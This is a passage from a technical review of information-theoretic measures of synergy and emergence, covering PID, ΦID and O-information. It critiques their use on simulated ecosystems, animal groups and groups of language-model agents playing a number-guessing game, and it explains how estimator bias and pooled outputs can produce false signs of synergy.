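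The researchers tried the criterion on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Moving shapes called particles can form on the grid and collide. The researchers simulated collisions on a grid of 225 cells and used the types of particle present as the macro signal. The types present before a collision predicted those present 1,000 steps later better than the cells' separate predictions added together, with a Ψ of 0.58.

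A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the sum counts the same information once for every member that carries it. To see how this hides synergy, extend the second team so that each agent posts two bits per round. One is the bit it posted before, so that the team's parity still carries over nine times out of ten. The other is a common bit, the same for all three agents, which also carries over nine times out of ten. The macro signal consists of the parity and the common bit:

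| In bits | Value |
|---|---|
| The macro signal's prediction of itself | 1.06 |
| Each agent's prediction of the macro signal | 0.53 |
| Sum over the three agents | 1.59 |
| Ψ | −0.53 |
| Synergy, from the parity | 0.53 |

Each agent predicts the common bit, so Ψ subtracts that information three times although it occurs only once in the macro signal. With ten such agents, Ψ would be −4.25, but the synergy would still be 0.53.

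Sas and colleagues correct for this by adding the repeated information back. Their first correction takes the redundancy common to all n members and adds it n − 1 times. In the example, this adds 0.53 bits twice and gives the right answer, 0.53 bits. Further corrections deal with information that only some members share.

In a standard simulation of flocking, the macro signal was the centre of mass of ten simulated birds. When the birds did not avoid each other, they circled in a rigid formation, and Ψ averaged −1.39. The first correction raised this average to 0.66. In a looser flock, the same correction raised Ψ only from 0.63 to 0.78. In recordings of six schools of ten fish, correction raised the average from −0.01 to 0.98.

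The correction removes a penalty on groups whose members move alike. It is harder to tell whether the new scores are accurate, because nobody knows how much synergy a school of fish has. The researchers had expected a positive score because the schooling is visible. With all the corrections applied, the rigid formation scored higher than the looser flock, reversing the original ranking. The researchers describe this as emergence driven by redundancy and call for more simulations before drawing firm conclusions.

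The corrected Ψ also needs a redundancy function, and Sas and colleagues used MMI, which treats equal amounts of information as the same information. If three agents have no contact, each usually repeats its own last bit, and the macro signal is the list of all three bits, then the original Ψ is zero. The first correction raises it to 1.06, although the agents share no information.

Even without the correction, a positive Ψ doesn't require interaction. The most scattered flock in the simulations, whose movement was almost random, still scored about 0.34. To see how this can happen, suppose ten agents drift independently, their positions follow bell curves, and each agent's position has a correlation of 0.9 with its position one step later. The average position then has a Ψ of about 0.59 bits. This synergy is real, but it comes from the choice to average, because the average predicts its own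 next value well while each agent determines only a tenth of the average and predicts it poorly.

### Integrated information decomposition

PID treats its target as a single variable. When the target is a group's future, that future has several parts, and it matters which of them the information reaches. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) therefore labels information at both ends. For two agents, information can start as redundant, unique to agent 1, unique to agent 2 or synergistic, and it can end in any of the same four forms, which gives 16 atoms. A few have simple examples:

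| From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to 1 | Unique to 1 | Agent 1 keeps its own bit |
| Unique to 1 | Unique to 2 | Agent 2 copies agent 1's last bit |
| Redundant | Redundant | Both agents always post the same bit, which alternates |
| Synergistic | Unique to 1 | Agent 1 posts the XOR of both last bits |
| Synergistic | Synergistic | The pair's parity carries over |

Emergence capacity is the sum of the four atoms that start as synergy. Rosas and colleagues divide it into downward causation, where the group's joint state predicts something about individual members (as in the fourth row), and causal decoupling, where it predicts only another joint property (as in the last row). In the last row, the parity has, in their words, "a life of its own", since no member's bit predicts it or is predictable from it. The distinction is useful for studying agents because only downward causation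 would be visible in what particular agents do next.

A simpler measure, whole-minus-sum integrated information, takes the mutual information between the group's current and next states and subtracts the mutual information between each member's current and next states. If two agents always post the same alternating bit, the group's current state gives one bit about its next state, and so does each agent's, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1. A revised version adds back the smallest mutual information between any member's current state and any member's next state, which raises the score to zero in this example.

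ΦID has the same main weakness as PID: mutual information gives only nine equations for the 16 atoms, and the analyst has to supply the rest by choosing a definition of redundancy. With three agents, there are 18 × 18 = 324 atoms. *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano, 2026) starts from synergy instead. It takes simplified versions of the data, each without certain links between past and future, and finds the blend of these closest to the real distribution. The remaining distance is the synergy, which determines all the other atoms.

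Their version gave the expected result on simple test systems. For two agents that each flip their own bit, it found only unique information, whereas emergence capacity under MMI would include one bit of synergy. For a system that preserves parity, it found only the synergistic-to-synergistic atom. Liardi and colleagues designed each system to contain a single kind of atom, so the tests don't show how well the method separates atoms in a log that mixes many kinds.

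### Groups of species in a simulated ecosystem

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) tested whether groups that predict themselves can arise without anyone designing them. They used the Tangled Nature model, a simulation of species that evolve together. A string of ten bits defines each species, so 1,024 species are possible. About a quarter of the possible interactions between species exist, with random strengths that can help or harm. Individuals die at random. They reproduce more often when the species around them help them, and less often when conditions are crowded. Each bit of an offspring's string can mutate, which makes the offspring a different species.

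At low mutation rates, a small set of species coexists for long periods, although none of these rules refers to groups of species. Each period ends when a disruptive mutant sets off a reorganisation. As the mutation rate rises, reorganisations take up more of the time. Beyond a rate of about 0.05, the error threshold, no stable set of species forms.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulations at each mutation rate and scored groups of 1 to 15 species. For each group size they calculated organismal individuality for 10,000 combinations of species (the methods section gives a maximum of 100,000), beginning with the most populous. They divided each score by the number of species, K:

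score = I(S; S′) / K

Because the ecosystem keeps changing, they estimated the mutual information across simulations at the same generation rather than over time within a single run. They used a Gaussian formula, which would miss a rule like XOR.

At low mutation rates, groups of 3 to 9 species scored higher on average than single species. The best size changed with the mutation rate:

| Mutation rate | Size with the highest average score |
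|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 5–6 species |
| 0.04 | 3 species |
| 0.042 and 0.045 | 1 species |

Near the error threshold, the advantage of groups disappeared, and beyond it the scores fell to zero. Rajpal and colleagues also ran a neutral version in which all species interacted with equal strength, and there groups larger than pairs had no advantage. In the original model, the groups of six had strongly one-sided interactions, including those between predator and prey, which weakened as the mutation rate approached the threshold.

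Dividing by K allows the score to peak at a particular group size, because the undivided score can never fall as a group grows. If the species were independent and equally predictable, the divided score would be the same at every size. If they were exact copies, it would fall as the group grew, because the same total would be divided among more members. A peak at five or six species therefore suggests that the species' joint history provides information that their separate histories do not.

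But the peak doesn't show that the extra information is synergistic. Self-prediction can also rest on redundancy, as when every member repeats the same lasting signal. Dividing by K penalises exact copies but not noisy ones. Suppose a signal stays fixed during each run but differs between runs, and each agent takes a fresh reading of it every round. The agents never interact and have only the signal in common, and the variance of their errors is four times that of the signal. One agent scores 0.029 bits, because a single reading is unreliable. The score peaks at 0.054 bits per agent with six agents, because their errors partly cancel, and falls to 0.043 with 20.

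The neutral version is some evidence against this explanation for the ecosystem, because its species experience the same crowding but groups larger than two gained no advantage. Rajpal and colleagues also report that groups kept their advantage under other individuality measures, which take the environment into account. These results suggest that the pattern of interactions matters. They don't show how much of the self-prediction is synergy, because organismal individuality doesn't separate synergy from redundancy among the members.

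The researchers go further and argue that natural selection acts on the groups as units, but they measured how well a group's populations in one generation predict those in the next. They compared different rules of interaction, but did not remove a species from a successful group to see whether the others did worse.

The best size also doesn't identify any particular group. An average over 10,000 combinations could be high because most of them do slightly better than single species, or because a few do much better. The same species can also appear in many combinations, so an average for groups of six doesn't show which sets overlap or how many distinct groups exist. An analyst would have to keep the score of each combination and check every member's contribution to identify groups. The divided score is poorly suited to that check, because adding any agent that is more predictable than the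 group's average raises it, even if that agent is unrelated to the others.

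## Tests on groups of language-model agents

Most trials of these time-based measures have used simulations or recordings of animals. Riedl (2025) applied them to groups of AI agents that each run on a large language model. The paper, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and is probably the most thorough attempt so far to measure synergy among separate AI agents.

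### A guessing game without messages

Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent is told only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents can't exchange messages, and they can't see one another's guesses or how many others are playing.

The obvious strategy for one player is to guess the middle of the remaining range, but this can fail when every agent does it. If the target is 107 and there are ten agents, they all guess 25, then 12, 6, 9, 10 and 11. Ten guesses of 10 add up to 100 and ten guesses of 11 add up to 110, so the agents can't reach 107 by all guessing the same number. They need different guesses, such as seven of 11 and three of 10.

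Riedl notes that the game doesn't test whether a team outperforms an individual. An agent that chose the total by itself could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses.

In 7,150 preliminary games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each extra group member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. For the main experiment, Riedl used groups of ten and ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- In the Plain condition, agents received the rules and the advice to guess the middle of the remaining range.
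- In the Persona condition, each agent also received a short biography. One agent, for example, was a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who teaches coding to young refugees.
- In the theory-of-mind (ToM) condition, agents received a biography and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to adjust their own guess to complement the group.

The ToM prompt is therefore a direct instruction to behave in complementary ways. Every group that received it also had persona biographies, so the experiment shows the effect of adding the instruction to personas but not its effect alone.

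### From guesses to bits

The analysis turns each game into a handful of scores:

1. Subtract an equal share of the target from every guess. With a target of 107, the equal share is 10.7, so a guess of 12 becomes +1.3. The ten deviations add up to the group's error, which serves as the macro signal V.
2. Sort the values of each variable into two bins of roughly equal size, "low" and "high".
3. For each of the 45 pairs of agents, calculate the synergy that their current bins have about the pair's next bins, using I_min. The median over all pairs is the group's emergence capacity.
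4. Calculate the practical criterion, Ψ, for the group's error.
5. For each of the 120 triplets, calculate I₃ and G₃, and take the median of each.

I₃ is the information that three agents' current bins carry about the group's next error, V′. G₃ is the amount by which the triplet beats its best pair:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ,Xⱼ,Xₖ; V′)

G₃ = I₃ − max{I(Xᵢ,Xⱼ; V′), I(Xᵢ,Xₖ; V′), I(Xⱼ,Xₖ; V′)}

If the XOR of three agents' bins determines the next error, I₃ and G₃ are both 1 bit. If the three agents are copies of one another and each predicts the error perfectly, I₃ is still 1 bit but G₃ is zero.

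G₃ can reflect unique information as well as synergy, because a third agent can improve on the best pair by contributing only unique information. A positive G₃ therefore doesn't establish that there is synergy requiring all three agents. When no atom is negative, G₃ is an upper limit on that synergy, so a G₃ of zero rules out such synergy about the group's error. A G₃ of zero doesn't show that a pair is needed, since a single agent is enough when the agents are copies.

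Using only two bins discards a lot of information. If the boundary falls at each agent's own median, an agent that alternates between 5 and 6 looks the same as one that alternates between 20 and 21, although the two could have different roles. Riedl tests for roles separately, using regression models that compare the agents' deviations without binning them. One model allows some agents to guess consistently higher than others, and another also allows them to adjust at different speeds.

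### What each shuffle destroys

A score means little without a baseline, so Riedl compares each score with those from surrogate data. The log of a game can be viewed as a table with one row per round and one column per agent.

| Surrogate | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Row shuffle: reassign each round's guesses among the agents at random | The group's total in every round | The link between agents and guesses, including lasting roles |
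| Column shift: slide each agent's column by a different number of rounds | Each agent's own sequence | The alignment between agents in the same round |
| Joint block shuffle: cut the table into short blocks of rounds and reorder the blocks | The alignment between agents, and the order within a block | The longer order of the rounds |

The paper's main text describes the column-based surrogate as a shift, but its appendix describes a joint block shuffle, and the main results use block shuffles. With a joint block shuffle, a high score doesn't necessarily indicate coordination. For example, two agents might have no contact but each tend to repeat its own last move. A column shift preserves this habit, so the agents should score no higher than their baseline. A joint block shuffle breaks up the habit, so the same agents can score above their baseline.

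Comparing against block shuffles can also miss a perfectly predictable pattern in this game. A group that alternates strictly between too low and too high has an I₃ of 1 bit. But if every block is two rounds long, reordering the blocks leaves the alternation unchanged, so the baseline is also 1 bit and the score above baseline is zero.

Riedl also used a baseline of simulated agents that all follow the middle-of-the-range strategy. These agents react to the shared feedback but never coordinate, and they succeed only when the target is divisible by the group size.

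### Results for GPT-4.1

Each corrected score in the table is a group's score minus the median score of its shuffled versions. The p-values come from a test of whether the corrected scores in a condition tend to be above zero.

| | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Corrected Ψ | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
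| Corrected I₃ | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Corrected G₃ | Slightly positive, p = 0.026 | Near zero | Near zero |

Riedl reports that both emergence measures exceeded their baselines in all three conditions. The evidence is weakest for the theory-of-mind (ToM) groups, where the appendix gives p = 0.099 for corrected emergence capacity.

The theory also requires Ψ itself to be positive, which is a stronger result than exceeding a baseline. With two bins, the group's error can carry at most 1 bit about its next value, so Ψ can't be greater than 1 bit. The largest corrected value was 4.88, so the baseline for that group must have been far below zero, probably because Ψ subtracts ten separate predictions. A group can therefore count as evidence of emergence even when its Ψ is negative.

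I₃ was clearly positive only in the ToM groups. Riedl interprets this as a shift from chaotic to stable, predictable group behaviour. The contrast is harder to interpret because the correction uses block shuffles, so a corrected I₃ near zero in the other groups could reflect either chaos or a regular swing between too high and too low.

The ToM groups looked most like stable units, but their G₃ was near zero, so their triplets typically predicted the group's error no better than their best pairs did. They showed no sign of synergy that needs three members, and Riedl concludes that pairwise alignment supports their stability. All agents receive the same feedback and can't observe each other, so they adapt to the group's total and not to particular partners.

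The regression models showed differences between agents in many groups, more often in the Persona condition and even more often in the ToM condition. The particular biographies a group received didn't seem to matter. Some agents explicitly reasoned about roles. One wrote, "If my compañeros are clever, they'll flank me with 8 and 10".

The groups' success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl then tested whether synergy and redundancy were related to success. Because a game ends when the group finds the target, failing groups have more time to develop elaborate patterns. To avoid this bias, Riedl measured both quantities in the first ten rounds only, and weighted the results to allow for the 23% of games that ended sooner.

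Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Each increased the other's effect on the odds of success by about 27%. Riedl attributes this to redundancy keeping agents aligned on the goal while synergy lets them contribute different things. This is plausible, but Riedl randomised the prompts, not the amounts of synergy and redundancy, so something else could have affected both those amounts and the groups' success.

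A further analysis tested whether the ToM instruction improved success by increasing synergy. The estimated effect was small (0.034) and not quite significant (p = 0.053). It is also hard to reconcile with the low share of ToM groups that had significant emergence capacity, although the two analyses used different rounds and redundancy functions.

The choice of baseline could reverse the findings. When Riedl repeated the analysis of emergence capacity with three bins and removed each agent's linear trend, the Plain and Persona groups exceeded their baselines (p = 0.0004 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶) but the ToM groups did not (p = 0.991). Against the simulated agents, only the ToM groups exceeded the baseline (p = 0.025, compared with 0.999 for Plain and 0.896 for Persona). Riedl considers the simulated baseline stricter and more relevant to the question, because it accounts for what agents do when they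 only follow the feedback. It is probably the better choice, but a p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence from a test on 200 groups.

### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with 100 groups per condition on four other models. The p-values below combine all three conditions.

| Model | Games won (Plain) | Games won (Persona) | Games won (ToM) | Emergence capacity | Ψ | I₃ | G₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
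| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | p < 0.001 | p = 1.000 | p < 0.001 | p = 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | p < 0.001 | p = 0.015 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | p < 0.001 | p = 0.662 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 1.000 | p < 0.001 |

Emergence capacity was significant for every model, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose groups usually failed. The measure is therefore a poor indicator of whether a group can do its task. The ToM instruction gave the highest success rate only for Llama 3.1 70B, where it led by only two percentage points.

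The triplet results also varied across models. G₃ was highly significant for three of the four, so the finding that stable groups depend on pairs may be specific to GPT-4.1. The combined p-values don't show whether the extra information appeared in the ToM groups or the others.

Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, often got stuck in loops. Its agents noticed that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, but failed to conclude that the other agents must have changed their guesses. To break the loops, Riedl added an instruction telling agents to repeat their last guess after reconsidering it more than once. This makes an agent's next guess easier to predict from its last one, which could raise emergence capacity without coordination.

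All five models have since been superseded, and newer ones may well handle the game differently.

### Six hundred groups and one group

About 3.5% of the 600 GPT-4.1 groups (21) had a p-value below 0.05 for Ψ, fewer than the about 30 expected by chance. But when Riedl combined all 600 p-values with Fisher's method, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

These figures are compatible because Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values, so many slightly low values can amount to overwhelming joint evidence. If all 600 groups had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant individually, but the combined p-value would be far below 10⁻¹⁶. The combined result is good evidence that scores tend to exceed their baselines across the population of groups, but it gives almost no basis for calling any particular group synergistic.

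Changing the settings did little to raise the share of groups that were significant for Ψ, which was 5.8% with three bins and about 5% with only the first 15 rounds of each game. More groups were significant for emergence capacity, about 32% or roughly 190, though chance could account for up to about 30 of those. The share fell to 20% when Riedl used minimum mutual information (MMI) and a different correction for small samples.

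Even a reliable score for a group wouldn't identify the agents responsible, because each score is a median over pairs or triplets. Suppose seven of the ten agents form a team in which every pair has synergy, and no other pair has any. The team contains 21 of the 45 pairs, fewer than half, so the median is zero. With triplets, the median is zero even for a team of eight, which contains only 56 of the 120 triplets. A single XOR triplet, or two that share a member, wouldn't change the median.

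The triplet analysis that Riedl calls a "coalition test" measures how much triplets typically add, but it doesn't identify which triplets are coalitions. To identify them, an analyst would have to keep all 120 scores and apply the checks used for candidate hyperedges to each triplet.

### Decomposition as the standard for emergence

Riedl and Rosas use this experiment to support their argument that PID should be the standard for claims of emergence in AI. They observe that researchers apply the word "synergy" to interactions between parts of a neural network, to the advantage of a team over independent agents, and to the benefit a person gets from an AI assistant. Without a common definition, nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them. PID would provide a definition that, unlike an earlier notion of "emergent abilities" in language models, doesn't depend on how researchers score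 performance.

Riedl and Rosas answer four possible objections. One is that simpler measures, such as mutual information, are good enough. They don't want to replace these measures, but point out that the measures mix synergy with redundancy, so researchers need PID to understand what they have measured. Another objection is that O-information would do just as well. They reply that it is a useful summary, but that its meaning still depends on the distinction between synergy and redundancy.

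Others might prefer hypergraphs or theories of causal abstraction, which look for simpler high-level descriptions of a system. The paper argues that these describe the structure of interactions but not what type of information an interaction carries about an outcome. The remaining objection is that attention heads, teams of agents and human–AI pairs are too different to share one theory. The paper accepts that the mechanisms differ and says that testing the theory's predictions will settle the question.

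These replies defend PID better as a vocabulary than as a measurement standard. Riedl and Rosas call their criterion falsifiable, but whether a system has any synergy can depend on the redundancy function. Two unconnected agents that each usually repeat their own last bit have synergy under one redundancy function but not another, so researchers who agree on every definition in the vocabulary could still disagree about whether the agents are emergent.

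Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that no redundancy function is best for every purpose. In their reporting guidelines, they recommend adding a second measure from a different family that could give a different result. Riedl's experiment doesn't fully meet this standard because it used I_min and MMI, which give the same answer in the case where unconnected agents appear synergistic. A check with BROJA, which finds no synergy in that case, would have been more informative.

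Under the guidelines, researchers should also state how far their evidence goes, from detecting synergy to locating it, identifying its cause, controlling it and predicting it. Riedl and Rosas credit the experiment with locating synergy in "agent pairs, not triplets", which gives the group size but doesn't identify any particular pair. They also count the randomised prompts as causal evidence. This is fair in that changing the prompt changed the scores, but it doesn't show that the joint organisation of the agents caused what the group did.

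Their conjecture that ToM prompts shift groups of agents "toward synergy dominance" goes further than the experiment supports. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, the share of groups with significant emergence capacity was lowest under the ToM prompt, and the ToM groups' clearest gain was in I₃, which doesn't separate synergy from redundancy.

Riedl and Rosas also apply PID to people working with an AI assistant, without calculating every atom. They use a study by Riedl and Weidmann in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI. People did better with the AI's help even on questions it couldn't answer alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that the AI had no information about the answers to these questions, so the improvement can't come from its unique information or from redundancy. They also rule out the person's solo knowledge, and conclude that the improvement must come from synergy.

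The claim that the AI had no information is weak, because an AI that gives a wrong final answer may still mention the right formula or rule out a bad option, and a person could use that. The paper's definition of synergy also includes cases where the AI merely prompts people to recall something they already knew, because that knowledge doesn't show up in their solo answers. This makes the category so broad that a written reminder would qualify.

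### Other studies of AI agents

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have recovered known overlapping teams of AI agents using O-information, PID or ΦID. The nearest attempt, *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026), used pairwise mutual information to look for teams that did not overlap. The study used reinforcement learning to train twelve small neural networks, rewarding them for choosing the same action as their partners. The networks were in three groups of four, each made up of two pairs.

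The researchers calculated the mutual information between the internal activity of every two agents and split the resulting network where its links were weakest. In four of five runs, the first split kept all three groups intact. Further splits recovered all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups during training, the method found the new groups, even though the average reward had returned to its old level.

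As a control, Berg and colleagues trained agents separately to imitate one of three fixed rules, so agents with the same rule acted alike 98.4% of the time without any contact. Clustering the agents by behaviour found three perfect but false coalitions. Clustering them by internal activity found none when each agent received its own random input, but the false coalitions reappeared when all agents received the same input.

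This last result also raises a doubt about the main experiment, in which agents in the same group received a common target signal as part of their input. That signal could have made their internal activity similar even without coordination. The method would also miss an XOR triplet because it uses only pairs of agents, and it can't find overlapping groups because each split puts every agent on one side or the other. The researchers mention overlapping coalitions only as a direction for future work.

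*FlowMAS* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses PID to build teams instead of finding them. It trains a system to design workflows for language-model agents. When several agents send messages to the same recipient, the system earns a reward if the combined messages match the correct answer better than their separate and shared contributions would explain. Averaged over three language models, its workflows scored 8.17 points higher than hand-designed teams on tests of mathematics, coding and reading. Each team's membership is known from the start, so these results don't show that the measure could find a team in a log. The system also earned rewards for balanced communication and for trying new designs, so the gain isn't due to the synergy reward alone.

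Some studies have examined the parts of a single trained system rather than groups of separate agents. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), the work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues on disabling attention heads, applies ΦID to every pair of heads and ranks each head by how much of its shared information is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas note that this measures the density of pairwise synergy, not synergy in larger groups. The models' middle layers were the most synergistic, a pattern absent before training. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) compares a ΦID measure of emergence inside reinforcement-learning agents with their rewards during training, and reports that the two tended to rise together.

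Some work on teams uses "synergy" in a different sense. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a team has "strong synergy" if it outperforms its best member. Teams of language-model agents fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1% on machine-learning benchmarks. A team could have a lot of synergy in the information-theoretic sense and still fail this test. The guessing game is an example, because a single agent that controlled the total would find the task easy.

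In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) cite Riedl's experiment among the work that they say establishes "genuine emergence" in groups of language-model agents. That claim is stronger than a population-level excess over shuffled baselines can support. In their own experiments, they had ten identical agents play six games, including the number-guessing one, and controlled which agents could see others' past moves. They measured how well the groups performed but did not measure their synergy.

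Their design could still help test the measures. One of their networks joins two communities by a bridge, so an analyst knows in advance which agents can influence which. In all six games, agents responded to the past moves they could see. A similar network in which the two communities share several members would provide overlapping groups with a known structure.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares language models with groups of 2 to 17 people who had earlier played the same guessing game. In some games, the players also learned how far off their total was, which helped people considerably but gave the models little consistent benefit. People usually improved from one game to the next, while most of the models barely did.

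The largest difference between people and language models was in how often players changed their guesses. When groups of 10 to 17 people knew the size of their error, 19% of the players kept the same guess for an entire game, which left the others with fewer changes to adjust to. No language-model player did this. Keeping a constant guess can help the group, but a player who never changes has zero entropy and so carries no information about anything. Under every measure in Riedl's analysis, such a player would appear to contribute nothing, even if the group succeeded because of that player.

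## Synergy that appears without coordination

O-information (Ω) can also err in the other direction, by indicating synergy among agents that have no contact with one another. This can happen when the log is too short or when the analyst includes a quantity computed from the agents' own actions. Even with perfect data, a negative Ω can be weak evidence of coordination, because most large systems drawn at random have one.

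### Short logs

Suppose three agents toss separate fair coins for 100 rounds. Their true Ω is zero, and each round is as likely to contain an odd number of 1s as an even number. But the log of these rounds will rarely split evenly. If 55 rounds are odd, the log looks as if the agents followed a very weak XOR rule, and the naive estimate of Ω, which treats observed frequencies as true probabilities, is about −0.007 bits. An equal excess of even rounds lowers the estimate just as much, so averaging over many logs doesn't cancel out these chance imbalances.

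The average size of the error follows from the Miller–Madow approximation, a formula from the 1950s. A short log misses some patterns by chance and so makes the agents look more predictable than they are. If m patterns are possible and the log has N independent rounds, the naive estimate of entropy falls short by about (m − 1)/(2N) nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) For n fair bits, m is 2 for a single agent, 2ⁿ for the whole group and 2ⁿ⁻¹ for the group with one member missing. Substituting these shortfalls into the entropy formula for Ω gives

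bias = −[(n − 2)(2ⁿ − 1) + n(2 − 1) − n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)] / (2N)

For three bits, the bracket is 7 + 3 − 9 = 1. For four it is 30 + 4 − 28 = 6, and for five it is 93 + 5 − 75 = 23.

| Independent fair bits | Bias in nats | Bias over 100 rounds, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1/(2N) | −0.007 |
| 4 | −6/(2N) | −0.04 |
| 5 | −23/(2N) | −0.17 |

Counting the subsets whose parity can be uneven by chance gives the same numbers. Each set of three adds 1 to the bracket, each set of four adds 2, and each set of five adds 3. Five agents contain ten sets of three, five sets of four and one set of five, which makes 10 + 10 + 3 = 23. For ten agents the bracket is 3,084, so even with a log of 10,000 rounds the estimate has a bias of about −0.22 bits.

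The bias also grows quickly when agents have more than two options. For three independent agents that each choose among K equally likely actions, it is −(K − 1)³/(2N) nats, so ten actions make it 729 times as large as two. Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, simulated triplets with 2 to 50 possible values and 500 to 20,000 samples. Independent triplets leaned strongly towards synergy, most of all when N was between K² and K³. With 50 values and 10,000 samples, the average estimate was −3.11 bits. The lowest possible value for such a triplet is −5.64, so the estimate was closer to perfect synergy than to the true value of zero. (The formula itself breaks down here and gives an impossible −8.5 bits, because 10,000 samples can't cover 125,000 combinations.)

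For three bits with a real XOR-like relationship, the bias is in the other direction, at +3/(2N) nats. A short log therefore makes real synergy look slightly weaker, while it makes independent bits look synergistic.

Independent agents can even appear redundant when the log is extremely short. If 20 agents toss coins for 200 rounds, almost every round produces a new pattern, even with one agent left out. The estimated entropy is therefore about log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, both for the whole group and for every group of 19. The naive Ω is about +4.7 bits, although the true value is zero.

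### What corrections can repair

Gehlen and colleagues derived a correction for Ω from the Miller–Madow approximation. The correction requires the number of possible patterns, which an analyst rarely knows, so they used the number of patterns that occurred in the data.

They tried it on blood measurements and other health data from 1,684 participants in the Young Finns Study, sorting each variable into ten bins. Simulated independent triplets with the same sample size had an average naive Ω of −0.377 bits, and the correction only raised it to −0.142. In a sample of that size, nearly a fifth of the 1,000 possible combinations would be missing by chance, so the correction counted too few combinations. The real triplets' scores peaked almost exactly at the average for the simulated ones. So most of the triplets with a negative Ω were probably independent, or had synergy and redundancy that canceled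 out.

The correction was more reliable for ranking triplets. The top five were the same before and after the correction once the researchers had excluded some variables, and 36 of the top 50 stayed on the list. But the correction made the estimates worse for independent variables with fewer than about K² samples.

Better entropy estimators are available. La Torre, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *To BEE or Not to BEE*, compared 18 of them on entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information. On the same 500 samples from a small computer program, the naive method gave a conditional mutual information of 0.004 and the Chao–Shen estimator gave 0.127. Across their experiments, Chao–Shen and a related estimator, Chao–Wang–Jost, approached the true values fastest. They didn't test Ω, which combines many entropies whose errors partly cancel, so an estimator that improves each entropy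 won't necessarily improve Ω by as much.

Analysts can also estimate the bias with surrogate data, by shuffling each agent's rounds separately many times and averaging Ω over the shuffled logs. Gehlen and colleagues considered this too slow for large searches because it must be repeated for every triplet. They recommend simulating independent variables with the same number of samples and bins, which provides one benchmark for all the triplets.

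Subtracting the average bias doesn't remove the random variation around it. A search that picks the lowest of many scores will still tend to pick groups whose scores are low by chance, so it also needs a correction for testing many groups. No correction can recover a pattern if the log is too short to contain enough examples of it. Pérez-Reche notes that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the order of the dependence.

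Shuffling also fails when each round resembles the one before. Suppose three unconnected agents toss new coins every tenth round and repeat the results in between. A log of 100 rounds then contains only ten separate observations, so the bias in its synergy estimate is roughly ten times that of 100 independent rounds. Shuffling breaks up the repeats, so the surrogates look like 100 separate observations and the original log appears more synergistic than they do, although the agents have never interacted. For this reason, *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics* (Sánchez, Papamarkou and colleagues, 2026) generates its baselines with new simulations instead of shuffling individual time points. For a log from a real system, shifting each agent's column by a different number of rounds preserves most of the repetition.

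### Verdicts, totals and other pooled outputs

A longer log doesn't remove the synergy that appears when the analyst adds a variable that combines the others. Suppose three agents vote yes or no by tossing separate fair coins, and the log also records the majority verdict. Each of the four variables has an entropy of 1 bit and their joint entropy is 3 bits, so the total correlation (TC) is 1 bit.

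The dual total correlation (DTC) is the joint entropy, here 3 bits, minus the uncertainty left in each variable when the others are known. The verdict has none left, because the votes determine it. A vote can be worked out from the verdict when the other two votes differ, but when they agree, they already determine the verdict, and the third vote is equally likely to go either way. Each vote therefore keeps half a bit of uncertainty on average, and DTC is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 bits. Ω is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 bits, although no agent responds to any other.

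Liardi and colleagues prove in *Statistical Dark Matter* (October 2026) that this happens with any way of pooling independent inputs. For any set of variables, singling out one as the "output" gives

Ω(inputs and output) = TC(inputs) − DTC(inputs, given the output)

Independent inputs have a TC of zero, and DTC is never negative. Ω is therefore zero or negative for any function, deterministic or random. It is zero when knowing the output creates no dependence among the inputs, for instance when the output copies a single input.

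The synergy comes from Berkson's paradox, also called "explaining away". One agent's vote gives no information about the others until the verdict is known. If the verdict was yes and one agent voted no, the other two must have voted yes.

The usual checks on candidate groups don't catch this. The set of four passes the drop-one test because removing the verdict raises Ω to zero and removing any voter raises it to −0.12. Each pair of voters plus the verdict also passes, so a search would return four overlapping groups from three agents that never interacted. Larger panels look even more synergistic, with an Ω of −0.88 bits for five voters and about −7 bits for 101.

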